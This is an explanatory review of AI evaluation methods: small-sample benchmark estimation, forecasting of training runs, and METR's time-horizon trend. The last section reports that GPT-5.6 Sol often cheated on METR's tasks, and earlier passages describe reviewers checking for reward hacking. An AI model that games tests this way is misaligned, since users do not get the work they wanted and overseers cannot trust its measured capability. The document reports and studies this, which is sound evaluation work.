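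When a model is unlike its predecessors, their successes and failures correlate weakly with its own, so the corrected estimate is hardly better than the plain mean. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with 50 items, the corrected estimate's advantage over the plain mean fell from 30% in interpolation to 13% in extrapolation. With 200 items, the advantage in extrapolation was only 2%. On ImageNet, which has 50,000 items, the corrected estimate from 50 items had a lower average error than the plain mean of 100, but for the least similar models, the plain mean of 100 items did better.

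A poor predictor can make estimates worse. When *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) replaced the predictor in a study of deforestation with a cruder one, the method needed 40 labelled data points to reach a conclusion that the ordinary method reached with 35. Kawano and colleagues found the same problem when they estimated the accuracy of phi-4, a Microsoft language model, on each of 34 types of task from a tenth of the items. Correcting the estimates with predictions taken from a single earlier model's answers raised the root-mean-square error from 8.2 points to between 10 and 11.

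The remedy is to multiply the correction by a factor estimated from the data. This factor is close to 1 for a good predictor and close to 0 for a useless one. In the worked example, a factor of 0.5 would give 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.076, or 0.762. For phi-4, the factor was about a third, and the error returned to roughly that of the plain mean. When Kawano and colleagues used the pass rate of many earlier models instead of one model's answers, the factor was close to 1 and the error fell to 7.4 points.

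### Unlucky samples

A random sample can still be unrepresentative by chance. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows that most random subsets of a benchmark give small errors but a few give much larger ones. Language models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so a subset that is too easy raises nearly all their scores.

Testing more models on the same subset doesn't average this error away. Ling and colleagues give the standard deviation of the shift in the models' average score as

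shift = c × σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

Here M is the number of models, ρ is the average correlation between their results, and σ is the standard deviation of a model's results across items. The factor c depends on subset size and is 0.138 for 50 items out of 1,000. With σ = 0.45 and ρ = 0.3, the shift is typically 3.8 points for ten models and still 3.4 for a thousand. A shift that affects all models about equally changes their ranking less, which helps explain why the plain mean can rank models fairly well from few items.

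The paper's own method, BestRand, is designed to avoid the unlucky subsets. It draws a pool of four times as many items as needed and runs five existing models on the pool. It then draws 128 random subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which the five models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. The new model's score is its plain average on that subset, so the method has no fitted weights that could fail for a stronger model.

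When the target models scored higher than the source models, BestRand had an average error of 1.7 points, compared with 2.0 for an ordinary random subset. The methods that learn from past results all did worse than the random subset. Two that choose items by clustering had errors of 2.4 and 2.5 points, and two that fit a predictor were off by 16 points or more. The methods ranked in the same order when the sources were older models and the targets were newer ones.

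This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues and Bowyer and colleagues found for stronger models, where the plain mean beat nearly every method that relied on earlier results. But it is weaker evidence about extrapolation, because the learned methods in the main experiments had only five source models and did little or no better than random subsets even for ordinary targets. Ling and colleagues found that these methods improve with more source models and can then match BestRand.

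### Separate estimates for each type of task

An overall score may hide a weakness in one area, so evaluators often want a separate score for each type of task. In the phi-4 experiment, splitting the tested items by type left about 27 per type, too few for a precise estimate. Kawano and colleagues' method, prediction-powered smoothing, computes a corrected estimate for each type and then moves it towards the value expected from a pattern fitted to all the types. In the best version, the pattern includes how difficult each type was for earlier models.

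The pull depends on how noisy the estimate is. The weight on a type's own estimate is

weight = V / (V + d)

where V is the variance of the true accuracies around the pattern and d is the variance of the estimate. If the true accuracies typically differ from the pattern by 6 points and the estimate has a typical error of 8, the weight is 36 / (36 + 64), or 0.36. An estimate of 50% where the pattern gives 60% would then become 56.4%. As the number of tested items grows, d shrinks and the method relies more on the type's own results.

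With earlier models' pass rates as the predictor, smoothing reduced the error for phi-4 from 7.4 to 6.1 points. Grouping the task types by benchmark, so that related types influence each other more, reduced it to 5.9. The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 93% to 95% of the time. Because the pattern is fitted to the target model's own estimates, it can adjust to a generally stronger model. However, Kawano and colleagues did not restrict the source models to weaker ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain when predicting a stronger model from only weaker ones.

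### ProEval's much larger savings

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report far greater savings from choosing items deliberately. Their Google DeepMind project, *ProEval*, uses source models to learn which items models tend to get right or wrong together. Each answer from the target model then changes the predictions for related items, and ProEval next tests the item that would most reduce the uncertainty about the overall score. They report that it needs 8 to 65 times fewer items than competing methods to come within one percentage point of the true score.

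The best-performing version of ProEval tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, on 1% of the items. Its errors on nine benchmarks ranged from 0.2 to 6.7 points, compared with 4.0 to 10.8 points for random sampling. On some benchmarks, ProEval was accurate to within one point after only one or two answers. That few answers provide very little information about the model itself, so almost all of this accuracy must come from the source models.

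This works when the target resembles the sources, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was a favourable case. The 16 models in the study included later ones, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the experiment did not test whether ProEval could predict a model stronger than all its sources. Huang and colleagues assume that all the models' results come from the same statistical distribution, and acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual targets. In one test, using the wrong source models increased the error by up to 100 times.

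ProEval therefore groups models by their results on other benchmarks and uses only source models from the target's group. If the group has fewer than three models, it gives no estimate. A newly released model may have no earlier results to group it by, in which case ProEval uses all the source models. When Huang and colleagues treated Gemini 2.5 Flash as new, ProEval's errors for it were still below five points, though Gemini 2.5 Flash's place among the sources was as favourable as before.

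ProEval also chooses items for their information value, not at random, so the evaluator can't use them to correct the predictions as in the worked example. Checking the predictions against a separate random sample of 50 items would probably reveal an error as large as the 13.6 points that regression made in extrapolation, but not one of two or three points.

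## NeuNeu's forecasts within a training run

The methods in the last section estimate the score of a finished model. Developers also want to know during training how good a model will be at the end, so that they can stop a poor run early and use the computing time for a better one. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network called NeuNeu to make such forecasts. It takes a model's scores from the first fifth of a training run and predicts the rest.

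### Loss and task scores

The loss measures how well a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 90% gives 0.11. Developers track the average loss on validation text, which the model does not train on.

This average falls so smoothly that simple formulas, known as scaling laws, can describe it. The most widely used one dates from 2022:

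loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Researchers estimate the other five quantities from small training runs. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. If α were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the second term.

Scores on tasks are less regular. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on a single task varies considerably between checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, especially when the model is small. A common way to predict a task score is a logistic law, which uses the same S-shaped curve as item response theory but with loss in place of ability:

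accuracy = b + a / (1 + exp(−k × (loss − L0)))

Suppose a test has four options per question, so guessing gives b = 25%, and suppose a = 60%, k = −5 and L0 = 2.8. Accuracy rises only from 26% to 28% when the loss falls from 3.6 to 3.4, but from 48% to 62% when the loss falls from 2.9 to 2.7.

The law assumes that models with the same average loss get the same score. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) found in *Capability Salience Vector* that this assumption often fails for openly available models. They also trained two series of models on different mixtures of the same data sources, and models trained with the same amount of computation scored differently on some tasks. To correct for this, they weight each token's loss before averaging, using weights learned from models with known scores. The resulting predictions had a mean squared error of around 0.001 on six benchmarks, or a typical miss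 of about three percentage points.

Nor does one simple formula suit every task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy. Details of the experiment also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one set of experiments and followed a clean trend in another, which used more answer options and differed in other ways too. The 39% comes from a single earlier study, so the share could be different elsewhere. (All three researchers later worked on NeuNeu.)

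### Emergent abilities

Sudden jumps in performance are the hardest to forecast. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, on which smaller models scored near chance and larger ones did well. A curve fitted to the smaller models would not predict the jump.

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues questioned whether the underlying abilities jump at all, since the scoring rule can create the appearance of a jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right 50% of the time will get about 0.1% of answers right. At 80% per token, it will get 11% right, and at 95%, 60%. Steady improvement on single tokens can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. Changing the scoring rule removes some jumps but not all, as Lourie and colleagues note in their review of this debate.

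Forecasting depends on whether anything measurable changes before the score does. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes such changes visible by giving models part of the solution. It tests Delphi, a series of models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters, on the school word problems of GSM8K. Without help, Delphi models stayed near the bottom of the scale until their training computation reached 10^22 FLOP (single arithmetic operations). When the models could see half the words of a worked solution, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7%, and accuracy rose smoothly with computation.

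van Adrichem and colleagues then fit one S-shaped curve to all the results, with this sum inside it:

β1 × C + β2 × H + β3

C is the logarithm (base 10) of the computation and H is the amount of help. With invented values of β1 = 2 and β2 = 6, showing half the solution (H = 0.5) adds 3 to the sum. Using about 32 times as much computation raises C by 1.5, which also adds 3. Once we know from the small models how much computation has the same effect as a given amount of help, we can set H to zero to forecast how a larger model would do without help.

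A forecast that used hints, and only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP, predicted the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law missed by 13 points. The hints in this experiment came from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced the choice of each token. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The main comparisons involve families in which some models score zero and others do not, where an ordinary fit has the least useful data.

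### NeuNeu's inputs

NeuNeu needs only the beginning of one run to make a forecast, whereas hinting requires worked solutions and several finished models of the same family. However, NeuNeu must first be trained on a large collection of other runs.

NeuNeu's first input is the model's past scores on the task and the amount of computation between them. Suppose a model scored 50%, then 60% one unit of computation later, and the developer wants to know its score five units after that. NeuNeu receives the sequence 50%, 1, 60%, 5. Because these gaps are relative, developers can apply the same network to small and large training runs.

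The other input is the list of probabilities that the latest checkpoint gave to 256,000 tokens of validation text. Hu and colleagues use the whole list because averaging can hide differences between models. For example, a model with a loss of 1 on every token has the same average loss as a model with a loss of 0 on half the tokens and 2 on the rest. But the first gives every token a probability of 37%, while the second gives half of them 100% and the other half 14%.

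NeuNeu works with probabilities instead of losses, which made its forecasts more accurate. Hu and colleagues suggest this is partly because converting losses to probabilities magnifies small improvements on tokens the model already predicts well. A fall in loss from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the probability from 82% to 90%, while a fall from 5.2 to 5.1 raises it only from 0.55% to 0.61%.

The network's encoder compresses the 256,000 probabilities. Each of its four layers slides filters along the list in steps of 16, which makes the list about 16 times shorter. The encoder then turns the four remaining positions, with 64 numbers each, into a single summary vector. A six-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines this vector with the score history. NeuNeu has 19.5 million parameters and makes a forecast in a few seconds on a laptop processor.

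### Five forecasts and the pinball loss

NeuNeu estimates the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles of each future score. The true score should fall below the 90% quantile nine times in ten. The 50% quantile, or median, is the main forecast, and the true score should fall between the 10% and 90% quantiles 80% of the time.

To learn these quantiles, NeuNeu minimises the pinball loss, which penalises forecasts differently depending on whether they are too low or too high. For a quantile τ, a forecast q and a true score y, it is

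τ × (y − q) if the forecast is too low, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is too high.

In the invented example below, the true score is 60%.

| Quantile | Forecast | Error in points | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10 too low | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 53% | 7 too low | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 56% | 4 too low | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 58% | 2 too low | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 62% | 2 too high | 0.10 | 0.20 |

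The total loss is 6.45. If the 90% forecast had been two points too low instead of two points too high, it would have added 1.80 instead of 0.20. Because a 90% forecast that is too low adds nine times as much loss as one that is too high by the same amount, the network minimizes its loss by setting this forecast high enough to exceed the true score nine times in ten.

### Training runs and test runs

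Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on DataDecide, a public collection of training runs. They used models of six sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained on 24 text datasets. This gave 144 runs and, with 66 tasks per run, 9,504 curves of accuracy over time. During NeuNeu's training, they deleted each score with a probability of 40% and added together the gaps on either side of it. This produced more examples and prepared the network for runs with missing scores.

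They tested it in four ways, always showing it the first 20% of a run.

| Test | Model sizes | New to NeuNeu | Already familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random seed | 90 million to 1 billion | The random numbers used in training | Sizes, text collection, architecture, tasks |
| New text collection | 90 million to 1 billion | The training text (C4) | Sizes, architecture, tasks |
| New model families | 70 million to 12 billion | Developer's recipe, text, sizes, sometimes architecture | Tasks |
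| New tasks | All of the above | 13 of the 66 tasks | The other 53 tasks |

The new seeds are very similar to NeuNeu's training data, which included runs of the same sizes on the same text. The new families differ from it much more. They are five Pythia models, from a series released in 2023, and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which combines the usual transformer layers with another kind of layer.

The new tasks probably resemble many that NeuNeu trained on. The 66 tasks consist of nine separate tests and the 57 subjects of MMLU. If the researchers choose the 13 new tasks at random, about 11 will be MMLU subjects, and NeuNeu will have trained on dozens of similar ones. This may be why its error was slightly lower on new tasks than on those it had trained on.

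### Accuracy of the forecasts

NeuNeu's mean absolute error over the 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the logistic law. The table lists errors in percentage points and also includes a learning-curve network called LC-PFN and a version of NeuNeu that uses only the score history. Its last row counts each of the 57 MMLU subjects as a separate task.

| Task | Training average | Logistic law | LC-PFN | Score history only | NeuNeu |
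|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| All 66 tasks | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The "training average" column shows the error from always predicting a task's average score in the training data. NeuNeu's error was less than a tenth of that on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a passage, but only a quarter lower on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

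Hu and colleagues gave the logistic law an advantage by supplying the true average loss at every future point, which a real forecaster would have to predict. But they did not give it the scores from the start of the test run. If a model scored five points higher than its loss suggested, NeuNeu could adjust for this, but the logistic law would probably keep underestimating the model. This may help explain why the law's error was about four times as high on the new model families as on the new seeds. A logistic curve shifted to pass through the observed scores would have been a fairer comparison. Hu and colleagues also left out the simplest forecast, which is to repeat the last observed score.

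The range from NeuNeu's 10% quantile to its 90% quantile contained 77.6% of the true scores, close to the intended 80%. This is an overall figure, so coverage may be lower for unfamiliar models.

Hu and colleagues also took pairs of runs with different settings and predicted which would have the higher final score on a task. NeuNeu was right 76.6% of the time and the logistic law 63.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The pairs include models of very different sizes, so accuracy may be lower for two similar candidates.

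### Sources of the improvement

Without token probabilities, NeuNeu still achieved about 90% of the full model's improvement over the logistic law. Hu and colleagues therefore credit most of the gain to the flexible predictor and the score history, and the rest to the token probabilities. Adding the average loss to the score history didn't help.

The 90% reflects two changes, since the network replaces a fixed formula and also uses the run's own scores. LC-PFN provides some evidence that using the scores is not enough. It receives the same score history but was trained on artificial curves, and its average error was no better than the logistic law's. Training on real runs therefore seems to be important.

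Judging token probabilities by the 10% figure may also underrate them. They reduced the error by only about 4% on MMLU subjects, which make up 86% of the tasks, but by an average of 16% on the other nine tests.

### Limits on the forecasts

NeuNeu needs data from the first 20% of a training run, so it cannot make forecasts for a model whose training has not begun. If a score stays at chance throughout that first 20%, the score's history provides little information, and NeuNeu has to rely on the token probabilities and on the way similar curves developed in its training data.

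The largest test model, a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, was 12 times the size of the largest source model. This is extrapolation in size, but weaker evidence about extrapolation in ability, because Pythia is an old series and its 12-billion-parameter model isn't necessarily much stronger than a newer model with 1 billion. The good result on OLMo-Hybrid-7B is encouraging for new architectures, though it comes from a single model.

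All 66 tasks are classification tasks, in which the model chooses among given answers, so they exclude most programming, long mathematical solutions and work with other software. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that performance may develop differently on tasks that require a model to write its own answer.

NeuNeu also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), which estimates attainable scores for a given compute budget, notes that post-training can substantially change scores without additional pretraining. An accurate forecast of the pretrained model's score could therefore be far from the score of the model users receive.

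### Learning-curve networks

Researchers were extrapolating learning curves long before NeuNeu, mainly to choose training settings. LC-PFN, published in 2023, is a transformer trained to complete many artificial curves generated from a range of formulas. Given the start of a real curve, it assigns higher probability to continuations that were common among artificial curves with a similar start. It needs no data from language models, but the accuracy of its forecasts depends on how closely real curves resemble the artificial ones.

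LC-PFN forecasts loss better than task scores. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 682 public training runs and compared forecasts of the logged loss or reward, again made from the first 20% of each run. Its skill score is 0 for a forecaster that repeats the last observed value and 1 for a perfect one. On pretraining loss, LC-PFN scored 0.66, so its typical error was about a third of the error from repeating the last value. The best language model, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.70. LC-PFN's forecasts tend to level off smoothly, as loss curves usually do, but accuracy curves can also stall or fall.

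Zhao and colleagues also show how much a predictor can gain from near-duplicates of the test run. NCPL is a network that predicts loss from a run's numerical settings, such as model size and learning rate. They retrained it to use the start of the curve as well. Its skill was 0.79 when its training data included runs from the same experiment as the test run, and 0.28 when they removed those runs. NeuNeu's results on new random seeds probably benefit from the same kind of similarity, so its results on new model families say more about how it would do on someone else's run. (Zhao and colleagues tested a version of NeuNeu too, but they had retrained it to predict loss without token probabilities. Its low skill of 0.35 on pretraining is therefore not evidence about the published network.)

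Language models can read a description of a training run, which gives them an advantage over curve-reading networks. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that stopped part of the network from learning after step 150. The change took effect after the first 20% of training, so the observed curves didn't show it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right only 46% of the time. NeuNeu receives no description of a run's settings, so it could not have anticipated the change.

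### Predictions from expert solutions

NeuNeu uses the same validation text for every task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) instead uses expert solutions to the task in question, which the model processes without generating anything. One of the measurements is whether the expert's choice at each token was among the model's five most likely continuations. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rank many of the right steps highly, so these measurements can improve before the score does.

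Combining ten such measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 proxy metrics. For each task, Patel and colleagues choose the metric that extrapolates best within the early checkpoints, then use it to predict the score. They tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using the first 80,000 training steps to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million. Those steps are less than 6% of the run, whereas NeuNeu uses 20%. The average error over ten multiple-choice tests was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from computation alone.

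The errors behind these averages varied widely between tests. On HellaSwag, the proxy was off by 0.3 points and the loss by 9.4. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, the proxy was off by 6.9 points, while the prediction from computation was almost exact. The proxy was the most accurate of the three on only five of the ten tests. All the results come from one final checkpoint of one model, so some of the very small errors could be luck.

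### Forecasts during post-training

Patel and colleagues also followed the post-training of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a version of the model trained to reason before answering. Proxy metrics extrapolated well to nearly twice the computation, with an average error of about 4% of their range, and correlated strongly with accuracy on difficult reasoning tests (average rank correlation 0.84). Patel and colleagues did not forecast accuracy itself at this stage, so it is unclear how many points such a forecast would be off by.

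Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results, appears much harder to forecast. Reward curves are noisy, and in Zhao and colleagues' main comparison no curve-fitting method had a skill above 0.13. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.43, and about a third of its lead over curve fitting came from reading about the experiment.

More data did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to forecast training runs. It matched the best general language models on loss curves, but on rewards it did worse than repeating the last value. Its skill on rewards was −0.08 after training on 918 public runs and −0.64 after 8,727. Most of the added runs were pretraining runs. A later version had a skill of 0.22 on a different set of reinforcement learning runs.

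None of the methods reliably warned of runs that would fail. When a failure was only 2% of the planned training away, the best language models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, and LC-PFN did no better than chance. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the logged curves contain too little information, and propose that forecasters also examine the model's outputs, training data and internal measurements.

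## METR's time horizon and its trend

NeuNeu follows a single model through its training. To track AI progress over several years, evaluators have to compare models that have little in common, and most benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty for that. A test that could distinguish between models in 2020 is far too easy for those of 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scale for the whole period, based on how long tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

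Kwa and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend continued and also held for real software work, within five years AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR's first suite had 170 tasks, which took people between one second and 16 hours. Most involved software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one task in which the test-taker writes code that matches payments from different time zones and in different currencies, without processing any twice.

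METR starts by timing people on the tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current measurements, it hires professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by successful attempts, so one success after an hour and another after four hours give a length of two hours. When METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed while checking the task.

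The model then attempts the tasks through a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and passes back their output. METR picks a scaffold by trying the model on a small set of practice tasks. It runs the model six times on each test task, with a limit on time and tokens, and a program scores the results. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score through a loophole instead of doing the task.

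Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (log2 H − log2 L)))

L is the task length, H is the model's 50% horizon, and a is the steepness. This is the formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of the horizon as ability and the logarithm of the task length as difficulty. As in ADeLe, the evaluator fixes each task's difficulty in advance, but METR uses a single number for it.

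The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can keep working. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

### The curve for Claude Opus 4.5

On the original suite, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, at 289 minutes, and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, a difference of 3.42 doublings. For P to be 80%, a × (log2 H − log2 L) must equal log(0.8/0.2), or 1.386. Dividing 1.386 by 3.42 gives a steepness, a, of about 0.41 per doubling of task length.

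| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4.8 hours | 50% |
| 52 hours | 20% |

The curve is shallow, so doubling the task length from 4.8 to 9.6 hours lowers the predicted success rate only from 50% to 40%. If a new model had a curve of the same steepness and completed 60% of the 4.8-hour tasks instead of 50%, its horizon would be twice as long. A doubled horizon therefore sounds more dramatic than the 10-point gain in success rate behind it, and a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the horizon.

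The curve is also shallower than a constant failure rate would produce. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* considers the possibility that the 2025 paper's agents have the same chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. An agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would then have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the 80% horizon METR measured for Opus 4.5. Some short tasks are evidently hard for Opus 4.5 for reasons unrelated to their length.

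METR's results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 137 minutes on the original suite, support the same conclusion. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a particular two-hour task therefore shouldn't assume that GPT-5 has an even chance of completing it. To estimate its chance, they would need an assessor that uses information about what the task involves.

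### The choice of window

To measure progress, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling has the same height, and fits a straight line. If the line rises by one doubling every D days, the forecast is

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(days ahead / D)

The value of D depends on which models go into the fit. In January 2026, METR released a second suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, and gave doubling times for several periods (METR, 2026). Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on this suite. The table shows the forecast from that starting value for each doubling time.

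| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Forecast for early September 2026 | Forecast for late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 15 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 48 hours | 92 hours |

After one year, the fastest forecast is almost five times the slowest, although all three use measurements from the same organisation. The long window has more models, but it includes systems from 2019 that developers built very differently from current ones. The short window reduces this problem, but it has fewer models, so one unusually good release can change the slope.

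The scale may also distort the growth rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

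The best models crossed most of that flat stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of about 40 minutes. Some of the rapid growth in those years therefore reflects the scale more than improvement in the models. The 89-day window starts partway through this stretch, so its trend may be too fast to apply to longer tasks. However, the flat stretch can't explain growth since 2025, because the best models were already past it by then.

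### The 2025 forecast and later results

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. With a doubling time of seven months, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of 3.3 hours. METR had also noted that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024, and at that rate the horizon would have reached eight hours. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The four-month forecast is within this interval, while the seven-month forecast is below it.

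*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly a careful forecast became outdated. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster, and gave a one-in-five chance of a horizon above about 40 hours. Within a few weeks, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, half of her central forecast. Cotra, who had since joined METR, warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally but concluded that her forecasts had been much too conservative.

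METR's latest measurements also favour the faster trends. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new capability update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or 110 days.

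OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. Its time horizon has been reported as about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is well above the 15-hour forecast from the full series and a little below the fastest forecast of 48 hours. But the figure is rough and second-hand, and it comes from a different set of tasks. Switching task suites can change a horizon considerably. GPT-5's rose from 137 minutes on the first suite to 214 on the second, although METR says the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals.

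A working month is about 170 hours, or a little over two doublings beyond a week. The best models would reach a one-month horizon in the spring of 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in late 2027 at the original rate of seven months. Both dates are well before the 2030 limit of the forecast by Kwa and colleagues. They are for tasks like METR's, and the forecast for real work depends on whether results on such tasks carry over.

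### Running out of long tasks

METR needs tasks that a model usually fails, as well as tasks it usually completes, to locate the model's 50% point. The first suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and Time Horizon 1.1 had 31. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit. The interval for Opus 4.6 therefore extends to 66 hours. Its lower end, 5.3 hours, equals METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5, so METR can't firmly establish from the horizon alone how much better Opus 4.6 was.

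METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the second suite "nearly saturated". In May, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. This lower bound is hard to use in a trend line, because treating it as exactly 16 hours could make progress look slower than it was, while leaving it out would discard the newest and strongest model.

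The 80% horizon is less affected because it is shorter. It was about four hours for Mythos Preview, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The suite has many more tasks on either side of that length, so evaluators can use the 80% horizon to track a model whose 50% horizon is beyond the suite's range.

Near the top of the suite, results also depend more on how METR fits the curve. When a model fails few tasks, the fitted curve falls to 50% success beyond most of the data, so a small change in slope can move that point a long way. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the penalty that keeps a fit from following chance patterns, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The 320-minute horizon for Opus 4.5 and the doubling times in the table above predate the correction. Starting from a value 20% lower would reduce every forecast in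 the table by 20%, which is much less than the difference between the windows.

### Uncertain human times

The human times are uncertain too, especially for long tasks, where Cotra notes that METR more often has to rely on guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with this uncertainty included, which made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

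The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is expected, because if every human time were too long by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too long by that factor, which would shift the whole line on the logarithmic scale without changing its slope. METR's data therefore support a claim about the rate of growth better than a claim that a given model can do 12-hour tasks.

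An error that varied with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the published one.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often cheated on the tasks. The strictest treatment of the cheating gave 11.3 hours, an intermediate one gave 71 hours, and the most lenient gave more than 270 hours. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. Even if horizons double every 89 days, an increase that large would take more than a year.

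Counting a cheating run as a success is hard to justify, because the model hasn't done the task. Counting it as a failure is reasonable for measuring performance, since the user wouldn't have got the work they wanted. But this can understate the model's capability, because a model that found a loophole might also have been able to complete the task honestly.

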